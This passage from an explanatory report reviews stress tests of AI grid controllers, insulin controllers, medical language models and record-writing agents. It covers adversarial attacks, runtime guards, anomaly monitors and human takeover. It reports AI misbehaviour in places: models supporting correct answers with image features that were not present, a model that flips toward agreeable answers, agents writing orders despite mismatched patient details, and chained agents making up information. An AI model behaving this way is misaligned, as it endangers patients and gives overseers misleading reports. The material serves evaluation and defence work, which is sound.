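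Larger networks of this kind combine many such units, each either off (with an output of zero) or on. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a simple linear formula, so an optimiser can find its exact lowest score. But there can be far too many patterns to check individually. The controller trained by van der Sar and colleagues had three layers of 256 units, which allows up to 2⁷⁶⁸, or about 10²³¹, patterns. Good software can rule out most of them without examining each one, but the worst-case computing time still grows exponentially with the number of units. The size of the neural network therefore limits this method more directly than the size of the grid, although bigger grids usually need bigger networks.

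Faster methods calculate an outer limit on the network's possible behaviour rather than its exact range. One of these is abstract interpretation, which Tjhay and colleagues describe as representing a possibly infinite set of behaviours in finite form. If everything within the outer limit is safe, the network is proven safe. If not, the check is inconclusive, because the network may still be safe.

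A proof about one decision also leaves much of the system unchecked. The example proves that the network will order the battery to discharge, but not that the battery will respond or that the discharge will relieve the line. To prove that the grid survives, an analyst would have to include the nonlinear equations for power flow and follow their effects through thousands of decisions. For now, proving narrow rules, such as that a controller never stays idle when a line is badly overloaded, and testing the rest by simulation is more realistic. Such a proof also has to specify how large the errors in the readings may be. A proof that allows errors of 5% does not cover the zeros and huge values of the learned attack.

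### Language-model agents

Engineers have also begun to build grid assistants from language models. These assistants interpret a request and call conventional software to calculate power flows. They can fail when the software returns no solution or when the map of connected lines is out of date. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) found that most evaluations use standard test grids, prepared tasks or recorded data. They conclude that these evaluations don't fully capture corrupted measurements, outdated grid maps or failed tools.

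GAIA advises power-grid dispatchers and leaves the final decision to them. In rare events, its recommendations could reportedly be correct but late, or not urgent enough. A test that grades only the content of the advice would count these as successes. Testers should therefore set a deadline and count correct advice as a failure if it arrives too late for a dispatcher to use.

Many of these assistants check their proposals with a power-flow calculation, and some can undo a bad change. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that such checks show whether a proposal is feasible, but don't prove that the agent can never take an unsafe step along the way. The checks also don't help if the calculation is wrong. A simple stress test would be to make the power-flow software return an hour-old solution with a fresh time stamp, and count the run as a failure if the agent recommends an action based on it.

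### Evidence from control rooms

All the measured results above for reinforcement-learning controllers come from simulators, so they are not direct evidence of how such a controller performs in a working control room. Some language-model projects come closer to real operation by using real data. According to Al-Refai and colleagues, one automates analyses for a utility and another examines records of real disturbances. But analysing a utility's data is different from controlling its grid, where a mistake affects what happens next.

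Marchesini and colleagues note that operators currently rearrange the grid by hand, based on what has worked before. But none of the three simulator studies gave human operators the same false readings or line outages as the controllers, so the results can't show whether a dispatcher would have kept the grid running longer.

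## Stress tests of clinical AI

An automated insulin system works much like a grid controller. Every few minutes it reads a sensor and adjusts an output, and a false reading can lead it to do harm. It fails when the patient's blood glucose goes too low or stays too high. A language model that answers medical questions fails when its answer is wrong, or when its answer is right but it couldn't have worked it out from the evidence it had. An agent that can write to patient records may answer correctly and still leave an order missing, duplicated or in the wrong patient's record.

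### Insulin controllers and virtual patients

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and a program that sets the dose. Insulin keeps working for hours and cannot be removed from the body, so an overdose can make a sleeping patient unconscious even after the program has stopped the pump.

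*Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that the safety of an insulin control program depends on how the program and the patient's metabolism affect each other, so testing the code piece by piece is not enough. Developers therefore connect the program to a simulated patient, often one from the UVA/Padova simulator, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted this simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of such programs, according to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*.

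The simulator combines equations for digestion, glucose and insulin with models of sensor and pump errors. Its designers created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing the values in the equations from distributions that describe people with the disease. These virtual patients represent differences between people that a small group of laboratory animals can't. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, reports that simulating 24 hours of treatment takes under two seconds per patient, so all 300 could go through a day within ten minutes.

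The simulator replaced animal tests but not human trials, and the FDA accepted it only for certain insulin treatments, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in people. For example, *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that in the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Those versions also left out the rise in glucose that many patients have before waking. A controller that gave too little insulin at dawn could have passed every simulated test until the 2017 version added these patterns.

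Researchers still use the simulator to test learned controllers. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* used 20 virtual patients from an open-source version of the simulator to test a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Even if a controller kept all 20 safe, it could still fail in up to 14% of similar patients, according to the zero-failure formula.

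Testers must also decide how much time outside the normal range counts as a failure. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses three limits for any 24-hour period. Glucose must be below 70 milligrams per decilitre for less than 4% of the time, above 180 for less than 25%, and between the two for at least 70%. At one reading every five minutes, a day has 288 readings, so a run fails if 12 or more are below 70. However, these limits ignore how far glucose goes outside the range. A run with 11 readings of 40, a level that can cause seizures, would pass, while one with 12 readings of 69 would fail. Adding a limit on the lowest reading would fix this.

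### What falsification found in insulin controllers

Simulation also lets testers try faults that would be unethical to cause in a patient. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a 2011 review, lists sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, communication failures and meals the patient doesn't report to the system.

In *Model-based falsification of an artificial pancreas control system*, Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues (2017) searched for failures in an overnight insulin controller. They connected the real control software, without simplifying it, to a model of the patient. They wrote down properties that the controller should have, used a safety margin to pick out the interesting violations, and proposed changes to the software based on them.

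*In-Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms* summarizes a project that examined two types of controller. One adjusts the insulin dose continuously, and the other shuts off the pump when it predicts low glucose. The test disturbances included meals, extra insulin doses, sensor noise, failures of the tubing that delivers the insulin, and pressure on the sensor.

A project poster, *In Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms*, shows two of the violations. In one, the controller resumed insulin while glucose was too low. In the other, it stopped insulin while glucose was too high. Pressure on the sensor is one possible cause of the second. When a sleeping patient lies on the sensor, it can read well below the true glucose level, a false reading like that of the frozen meter on line B. The controller then stops the insulin, and the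 patient's glucose keeps rising.

*Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou and Ren, 2022) takes its faults from real recalls and from adverse events in FDA reports, so there is evidence that such faults happen. It also compares two controllers in simulation. OpenAPS, an open-source program, kept glucose in the safe range 93.5% of the time on average, compared with 79.5% for a simpler method. Real patients in a six-month clinical trial were in the safe range 66.2% of the time. The comparison with the trial favours the controllers, because simulated patients don't forget meals or ignore alarms unless a tester makes them.

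### Medical questions with the evidence removed

Researchers usually stress-test language models by altering examination questions, because these models have no equivalent of the virtual patient. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with at least one image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. The researchers asked the questions with the images and then without them. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

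| Model | JAMA, with and without image | NEJM, with and without image | 175 image-dependent questions, with and without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6, 82.9 | 80.9, 67.6 | 66.3, 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8, 74.9 | 80.0, 65.0 | 67.4, 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8, 82.7 | 80.9, 67.0 | 61.7, 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5, 78.4 | 75.9, 66.5 | 58.9, 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9, 68.9 | 66.9, 37.3 | 46.3, 3.4 |

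The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly with or without images. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged most JAMA questions to be answerable from the text, which may explain the small drops on JAMA.

The 175 image-dependent questions are more informative. Random guessing would score 20%, but four of the five models in the table scored 34–38% without the image. Some of them may have memorised the questions, many of which are public. The wrong options also provide clues to the answer. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%. With the image, the same change raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the wrong options were easier to rule out.

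Guessing a diagnosis without seeing the scan is dangerous, but the test partly forced the models to do it. The prompt required them to reply only with one of the options, so a model that followed it couldn't point out that the image was missing. GPT-4o often refused anyway, which a clinician would consider the right response, and so it scored 3.4%, the lowest in the table.

Some of the other results are weaker. Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score without images by 5.7 points (ten of 175 questions), which Gu and colleagues treat as a sign of shortcuts. With images, shuffling raised its score by 4.6 points (eight questions). They suggest that this rise may be random variation, but the fall could be random too.

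In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers conclude that the models rely on memorised links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the new images and kept its old answers would have scored far below 50%, so the models must have been using the images to some extent. The new images may also have been harder to read, as the researchers acknowledge.

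A manual check of the models' explanations found that some models gave the right answer but supported it with features that weren't in the image, a problem that no score had shown. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently, but the tests are easy to repeat.

### Rewriting the patient's story

Examination questions are also tidier than real patients' accounts. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models 240 invented cases, each in a clean version and an altered one. The alterations were of six kinds, with 40 cases for each:

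- padding the case with 30–50% irrelevant detail
- replacing medical terms with everyday language
- having the patient contradict the clinical findings
- adding strong emotion
- telling events out of order
- changing the patient's age, sex or background

On the clean versions of the padded cases, all seven models found 92.5–95% of the key facts. On the altered versions they differed widely. The clearest results come from the contradiction cases, such as a patient who denies drinking although blood tests point to alcohol damage. Shen and colleagues measured the "flip rate", the share of initially correct judgements that became wrong in the altered version. Their counts also show how many wrong judgements became right:

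| Model | Correct in clean version (of 40) | Became wrong | Became right | Correct in altered version (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 29 |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38 | 2 | 1 | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 9 | 2 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B with medical training | 28 | 14 | 6 | 20 |

GPT-5's flip rate is 9 out of 33, or 27%, compared with 6% for DeepSeek. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's training made it too agreeable, but they didn't test this. The flip rate excludes improvements. GPT-5 had a net loss of only four correct answers, and DeepSeek did better on the altered cases than on the clean ones.

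A low flip rate can also be misleading because a model that gave the same verdict whatever the input would look perfectly stable. Shen and colleagues believe they found an example in the compressed model, which stores its internal numbers in four bits each to save memory. It had one of the lowest flip rates, but its score for extracting facts fell by 60% on the padded cases.

The warning about flip rates is sound, but this model is a doubtful example. It was correct in 37 of the 40 altered contradiction cases. In another test, where patients described several complaints in everyday language, it picked the most urgent one in 39 of 40 cases, which would be hard to do without using their descriptions. It had clearly lost some ability to extract facts from padded text, but it wasn't ignoring its inputs entirely. The study also can't show how much of the weakness came from compression, because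 it compared the model with the larger Qwen3-Max instead of an uncompressed Qwen3-32B. Testers can check for a model that ignores its inputs by including cases where the alteration changes the correct answer.

The extraction score also has problems. It multiplies the share of key facts that an answer includes by the share of its stated facts that are correct, then divides by log₁₀(length + 1), with length in tokens (words or parts of words). A perfect answer one token long would score 1/log₁₀2, or about 3.3, yet the paper gives GPT-5 a score of 4.98. The researchers must have used a scaling factor that the formula leaves out, so the scores can only be compared within the study. These comparisons show differences that did not appear in the clean cases. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score by 39% but raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%.

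Shen and colleagues also report that medical training made Qwen3-8B less safe. The trained version did worse on the contradiction cases, but the evidence comes from one pair of models and 40 cases. After the cases were altered, the trained version did worse on 14 and better on 6. A split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time if the alterations had no real effect. The test for demographic bias is harder to interpret. In the published example, a 45-year-old male engineer reports crushing chest pain, while a 68-year-old female cleaner talks mostly about itchy feet and mentions a tight chest in passing. A difference between the answers could come from the wording as easily as from the patient's sex or age.

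Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the answers. It had an answer key, so its task was easier than that of Ghafouri's reviewers, who had to spot errors without one. Two clinicians checked 48 answers from each tested model, and Claude's scores agreed closely with theirs (a weighted kappa of 0.78–0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, if Claude overlooked facts in clumsy writing, its scores would make weak models look worse than they are. The cases also came from clinicians at a single institution.

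### Failure at a new hospital

In these studies, researchers chose what to change, whereas moving a model to another hospital changes many things at once, including the patients, the equipment and the way staff record their work. The best-known example predates medical language models and involves Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems. Epic offered a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

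The model ranked a patient with sepsis as higher risk than a patient without it 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76–83%, and guessing would give 50%. At the alert level the study examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays. The hospital could measure this from its own records without putting anyone at risk, which is a good reason to test any such model on local records before switching it on. The result applies to the version in use at the time.

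### Agents that have to find the evidence

Gu's questions and Shen's cases gave the model all the available information, but an agent has to look for it. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) gave models a brief description of a patient and let them ask questions, request examinations and order tests before naming a diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first choice was right 69% of the time when it had the full case, but only 35% when it had to gather the information itself. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 61% to 23%. Common mistakes included settling on a diagnosis too early and failing to rule out dangerous conditions. A model with a high examination score can therefore be poor at gathering information, even when every test result it asks for is accurate.

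The tools can fail as well. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested what happens to agents when they do. They started from MedAgentBench, the benchmark behind the potassium example, and removed duplicates to leave 300 tasks, 255 of them for testing. They then put a program between the agent and a simulated record system to cause six classes of failure:

| Class of failure | What happens | Tests |
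|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | The system rejects the usual search term, although its documentation gives one that works | 152 |
| Temporary error | The service is briefly unavailable | 255 |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | A search returns an old result | 71 |
| Patient mismatch | A search returns another patient's results | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | A search returns a preliminary result that differs from the final one | 104 |
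| Ambiguous write | An order times out, and it may or may not have been saved | 120 |

A run counts as a "safe success" only if the answer is correct and the record contains every required change and no forbidden ones, such as a duplicate order. This test is stricter than MedAgentBench's original check, which was based on what the agent tried to send rather than what ended up in the record.

The study includes 127,861 evaluations across all its experiments. The main experiment used eight small open models in nine configurations, because one model ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On tasks that a configuration had solved when all the tools worked, it failed 32.2–67.8% of the fault tests. The researchers chose how often each fault occurred, so these figures don't show how often the models would fail in a hospital. They may also understate the effect of a fault, because the tests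 include runs in which the agent never reached the step where the fault would have occurred.

Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents wrote to patient records even though the identifying details were inconsistent. An agent that stops when it finds such a mismatch avoids a forbidden change, but it still fails the patient if the order was needed. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that agents may also place different orders across repeated runs, even when nothing has gone wrong.

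### An order that may or may not have been saved

If an agent sends a potassium order and gets a message that the request timed out, it can't tell from the message whether the record system saved the order without confirming it or never saved it. Sending the order again may give the patient a double dose, but not resending it may leave the patient with none.

Always retrying is the worse policy when the order has already been saved. In 60 such tests, one model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning, created 51 duplicate orders under a rule to always retry and five without it.

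MedGuard, the guard that Zhan and colleagues designed, handles the timeout by checking the record:

1. Before the agent's order goes out, MedGuard searches the patient's record for equivalent orders.
2. After the timeout, it searches again and compares the results.
3. If exactly one new equivalent order has appeared, it treats the order as saved and does not resend it.
4. If none has appeared, it sends the order once more.
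5. If several have appeared, or the search fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

With MedGuard, none of the nine configurations created a duplicate in these tests. But the method assumes that a saved order becomes visible immediately and that nobody else is writing to the record. When the researchers hid a saved order from the second search, all four models in this follow-up experiment failed all 60 tests. MedGuard's rules require sending the order again in this situation, which is the mistake it should prevent. When another user placed an equivalent order at the same moment, the best result was 60 successes in 120 tests. Both situations could arise in a busy hospital, where a nurse and an agent may work on the same patient and several systems may hold copies of the record.

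### When a guard helps and when it does harm

MedGuard also checks that search results belong to the right patient, fetches missing pages, selects final results over preliminary ones and retries after temporary errors. On tasks that a configuration could solve when there were no faults, MedGuard raised safe success by 13.7–46.6 percentage points. The table shows five of the nine configurations. Its success rates cover all tasks, and its last column gives the number of runs with a forbidden change among 202 fault tests that required the agent to act.

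| Model | Success without faults | Success with faults | Success with faults and MedGuard | Unsafe records, before and after MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36, 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73, 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67, 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125, 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22, 71 |

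Llama and Phi completed more tasks with MedGuard but also left more unsafe records, possibly because a repaired search lets a weak agent continue long enough to write something wrong. Two other configurations also left more unsafe records, including Qwen3-8B with reasoning, which had the largest gain in safe success. A hospital that looked only at success rates would miss the increase in unsafe records.

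A count of unsafe records can also be misleading. In another experiment, with patient data from a different source, MedGuard reduced Qwen3.5-9B's unsafe records from 12 to zero, but the model's successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general one, so the agent kept repeating invalid requests and never placed the orders. Testers therefore need to report completed tasks, missing actions and harmful actions separately.

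Some of MedGuard's gain might come from telling the agent to check its work, which would be much simpler than building a guard. Zhan and colleagues tested this by giving agents a checklist and access to the same information as MedGuard. MedGuard still outperformed the checklist by 14–19 points with three of four models, but it had no clear advantage on 100 read-only questions from another dataset.

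The experiment also revealed that a temporary error meant for the agent's request could hit one of MedGuard's preliminary searches instead, where it did little damage. When the error was moved to the agent's request, MedGuard lowered the success of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, by 2.75 points. Anyone who tests a guard should confirm that each fault reaches its intended target.

All the models in the study were small, with at most 20 billion parameters. A leading 2026 model might check the record after a timeout without being told to, so the study's failure rates can't be assumed to apply to it. But no model can tell from the timeout message alone whether the order exists, and a stronger model that checks too early would encounter the same delay that made MedGuard fail. The tasks were simulated and followed only ten templates, and no clinician assessed how the errors would have affected a patient.

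### How close the tests come to practice

Agents in these experiments wrote to records without supervision, which hospitals rarely allow. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States in late 2025 for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* and concluded that healthcare agents work under near-total human oversight. A test of current practice would therefore include the clinician who approves the order and measure how many duplicates and omissions the clinician misses.

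There is still little evidence from real clinics. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small expert reviews. Testing agents one at a time can miss failures that appear only when they work together. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical agents that rarely made up information when tested alone but did so in nearly 14% of cases when they worked in a chain, because errors from one agent left the next without the facts it needed.

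## Making decisions more resilient after a failure is found

Once testers can reproduce a failure, engineers have to decide what to change. In the frozen-meter scenario, the reading for line B stays at 0.86 while the true loading rises, so the invented grid controller stops the battery too soon and the line overloads. Engineers should usually consider possible repairs in this order:

| Repair | In the frozen-meter scenario | In its favour | Main weakness |
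|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Upgrade line B so that it can carry the evening peak without the battery | Works whatever the controller does | Often slow and expensive |
| Restrict the operating envelope | Switch the controller off whenever line A is out | Quick and simple | Gives up the controller's help when it may be most useful |
| Add a guard | Block a command to stop the battery unless a second source confirms the loading of line B | Engineers can read and test the rule separately from the neural network | Fails if its own data are wrong |
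| Retrain | Train the controller on days with frozen meters | Can improve decisions that no simple rule covers | Can change decisions that used to be right |
| Provide a fallback | Keep the battery running at a fixed rate when readings conflict | Limits the harm from failures nobody foresaw | Performs worse, and may start too late |
| Rely on human vigilance | Ask the dispatcher to watch for readings that don't change | People can notice problems that nobody programmed a check for | People get tired, busy and used to trusting the system |

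The repairs near the top need fewer things to go right when danger arises. A stronger power line works even if nobody notices the frozen meter, whereas a dispatcher needs correct information, time and attention. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) applies risk-reduction strategies from nuclear engineering and other fields to AI, and recommends detecting and responding to problems where there is enough time to intervene.

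Most systems need several of these repairs, and all need a fallback. The same sequence of repairs makes sense in a hospital. If every order carries a unique number and the record system discards repeats, an agent can safely resend an order after a timeout. This removes the risk of duplicate orders, which MedGuard could only guard against.

### Adversarial retraining

Adversarial retraining exposes a controller to harmful disturbances while it learns. Ordinary training looks for the network settings θ that give the lowest average loss L, a number that is higher for worse decisions. Adversarial training looks for the settings that minimise the average, over all situations s, of

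max L(θ, s + δ), for δ in Δ

Here, s is the true set of readings, δ is an error in them, and Δ is the set of errors that engineers allow. The controller is prepared only for the errors in Δ that the attacking program finds.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) compared two attack methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the readings once, in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, like the gradient program of Tjhay and colleagues, so it usually finds more harmful errors. A grid voltage controller trained against FGSM had many more voltage violations under PGD. The controller trained against PGD also coped with FGSM, although it switched equipment about 40% more often under that attack.

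The second controller had the easier test, because FGSM is the weaker attack. The results are a good reason to train against the strongest attack available, but they don't show that the controller could handle a different kind of disturbance, such as a frozen meter.

A retrained controller can also fit the known failures too closely. If engineers add 500 copies of the frozen-meter evening to the training data, the controller might learn to keep the battery running whenever line B reads exactly 0.86 for three steps. It would then pass the original test but fail if the meter froze at 0.84.

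In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to defend programs that play the board game Go far better than any human. Earlier researchers had beaten such programs with "cyclic" attacks, which exploit a weakness in judging stones that form a ring. The defences were training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network design. Some of them stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with new versions of the cyclic attack. The researchers had chosen Go as a favourable case for defence, so engineers shouldn't assume that a grid controller will be easier to repair.

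Training on more varied disturbances reduces this overfitting, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). When Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues trained grid controllers with an opponent that disconnected lines, rewards were lower but varied less between training runs. They interpret this as a sign of robustness, but consistent rewards in training don't show how a controller will handle an unfamiliar opponent. When van der Sar and colleagues trained controllers this way, performance improved little under attack and became much worse in normal conditions.

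### Checking the repair with new tests

A test of the repaired controller should have four parts:

1. Replay the original failure to confirm that the repair works at all.
2. Vary it by freezing the meter at other times and values, and by freezing other meters.
3. Run scenarios that the developers have never seen, including ordinary days.
4. Search for failures again from the beginning, with at least the original budget.

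The new search can give misleading results, according to *DreamTest* (2026). Testers may rely on failures they recorded during training, when the controller was still changing, and a search that starts from known failures may just find them again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns each case on the final controller and counts only new failures.

Testers should run the system from before and after a repair on the same scenarios, because a lower failure count can hide new failures. Suppose the old controller fails 60 of 1,000 held-out scenarios and the new one fails 25. The repair may have fixed 45 failures and introduced 10. Engineers should examine those 10 before accepting the repair, because one of them could be a regional blackout. Once the developers have seen these failures, testers need new held-out scenarios for the next round.

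Testers can also concentrate on areas where early results look weak. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) simulated an AI system that answered science questions but had a deliberately planted weakness in chemistry. Adaptive testing detected the weakness much more reliably than sampling plans fixed in advance. If testers also use the results to decide when to stop, they need statistics that remain valid whenever they stop.

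### How a guard works

Suppose line B has a loading of 0.97 and line C has 0.90, and the controller proposes to rearrange a substation. A guard could handle the proposal like this:

1. It simulates the action and predicts a loading of 0.88 on line B and 1.03 on line C.
2. It compares the highest prediction with a limit, say 0.98. The gap between 0.98 and 1 allows for errors in the simulation.
3. Because 1.03 is over the limit, it blocks the action.
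4. It simulates alternatives from a short list. Discharging the battery would give 0.87 and 0.91, so it substitutes that action.
5. If no alternative is within the limit, it chooses the one with the smallest overload and alerts the dispatcher.

The last step matters because an outage can overload a line before the controller acts. If line B is at 1.10 and an action would reduce it to 1.02, a guard that blocks every action with a result above the limit would leave the line at 1.10.

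A guard that checks only one step ahead also can't detect that the battery will run out before an outage ends. To do so, it has to simulate the whole expected outage, which takes longer and depends on a forecast.

### A guard tested on simulated grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a one-step guard in Grid2Op. In the proposed two-level design, a learned policy chooses a general action and a lower layer checks it before carrying it out. Malik compared this design with ordinary learned controllers, with and without the guard.

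The stress test used a 14-bus grid with a forced line outage. Each controller had 20 runs of at most 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without guard | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary, with guard | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with guard | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The paper doesn't give the share of runs that failed, but the averages imply that the ordinary controller failed in at least 15 of its 20 runs without the guard and at least five with it. The two-level controller had no failures in 20 runs, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

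The ordinary controller still exceeded the limits with the guard in place, with an average peak of 1.14. According to the paper's appendix, the guard replaced each blocked action with no action, which can't relieve an overload caused by an outage.

In 30 runs without forced outages, Malik found that the guard increased average survival from 164 to 188 steps and average reward by 32%. But Malik doesn't report how many harmless actions the guard blocked, and calls the extra computing time negligible without giving figures.

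The case for the two-level design is weaker than the table suggests. The appendix lists only two kinds of action, disconnecting one line or doing nothing, so a controller that almost never has an action blocked may be doing nothing most of the time. Malik didn't test a controller that always does nothing. In the study by van der Sar and colleagues, such a controller lasted an average of about 1,700 steps on a 14-bus grid without attacks, far longer than Malik's runs.

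Malik also tested controllers on a larger grid without retraining them. All of them, including the ordinary one without a guard, survived all 200 steps. Its average peak loading was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the two-level controller with a guard, so this test doesn't support the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning is inadequate. The paper also describes the grid inconsistently, with 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another, though connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. The study is a useful illustration of a guard, but these problems make it poor evidence of how much one improves safety.

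### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A controller may make poor decisions when its inputs differ from anything in its training data. A detector can compare each new set of readings with that data and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. It should check how readings relate to each other as well as their individual values. For example, a reading of 0.86 on line B is ordinary on its own, but it is suspicious if it hasn't changed for half an hour while demand has risen.

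The detector's missed-alarm rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Suppose these rates are 5% and 1%, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. With 288 inputs a day, the dispatcher gets about three false alarms a day, and only about 9% of all alarms are real. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more unfamiliar inputs but add false alarms.

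A test that contains only dangerous cases can't reveal false alarms. *Diffusion-Based Stress Testing of Overload Monitoring for Resilient Emergency Cellular Networks* (2026) shows this problem in a mobile phone network monitor that detects overloads rather than unfamiliar inputs. The paper reports an F1 score, which combines the share of overloads detected with the share of alarms that are correct. After retraining, one version of the monitor scored 100% on overloads alone, missing none, but 66.8% on a mixture of overloads and normal traffic.

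If this version also caught every overload in the mixture, about half of its alarms were false. A monitor that raised an alarm for every sample would score about the same if half the samples were overloads. Another version ranked overloads above normal traffic almost perfectly, but its F1 score at the standard alarm threshold of 0.5 varied widely between training runs. The best threshold after retraining was about 0.33. Engineers should therefore recheck the threshold after every retraining, using a realistic mixture of cases.

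### Fallback and shared dependencies

A system degrades gracefully if it gives up functions in steps as conditions worsen, instead of stopping all at once. The grid controller could have these levels:

| Condition | What the controller may do |
|---|---|
| All readings agree | Use all its permitted actions |
| One meter disagrees with its neighbours | Use a value calculated from the neighbours and keep a larger safety margin |
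| Several meters disagree | Use the battery but not rearrange substations |
| No reliable data | Carry out a preset battery schedule and alert the dispatcher |

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue that a system should get more autonomy only if each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a preset response and a person responsible for escalation. For the frozen meter, the signal could be a difference of more than 0.05 between the reading on line B and the value calculated from nearby meters. The preset response would be to keep the battery running, and the dispatcher on duty would be responsible for escalation. Once the difference falls back to 0.05 or less, the controller should wait, perhaps for 30 minutes, before it returns to normal, so that it doesn't switch back and forth when the difference hovers around the threshold.

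A fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. Malik's guard simulated each action from the same observations that the controller used, so a false reading could have misled both. If the reading on line B and the value calculated from neighbouring meters travel over the same communications link, one broken link removes both. The San Francisco power cut created the need for help and also overloaded the people providing it.

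Gutfraind and Bier suggest combining filters of different kinds, so that one weakness is less likely to defeat them all. Engineers can test this with fault injection, which means deliberately breaking a component, data feed or tool to see how the system responds. For the grid controller, they should cut each shared link, power supply and time signal in turn, and confirm that the next level of fallback starts. They should also break the fallback while the controller is working normally, because a fault in an unused fallback can go unnoticed for months.

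### Whether a person can take over in time

A plan that relies on human takeover has to allow enough time for it. Suppose a power line disconnects after ten minutes above its limit. Readings arrive every five minutes, so the alarm may sound up to five minutes after the overload begins. The dispatcher needs one minute to notice the alarm, four to understand the problem and two to call a substation, so the whole response takes 7 to 12 minutes. If overloads are equally likely to begin at any moment between readings, the dispatcher is too late in 40% of cases, even with no other work to do.

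Testers should measure takeover times with real dispatchers in a simulator, without telling them when a failure will occur. Some trials should take place during a storm or a shift change, and the results should include the slowest responses as well as the average. A takeover also fails if the dispatcher acts in time but chooses the wrong action.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with grid operators for the AI4REALNET project. The tool suggests several ways to prevent overloads up to 24 hours ahead, and the operator makes every decision. All eight senior operators who use it at TenneT, a transmission operator, worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. They completed all of them, and four needed no help. Task success averaged 90 out of 100, and trust in AI support averaged 69.

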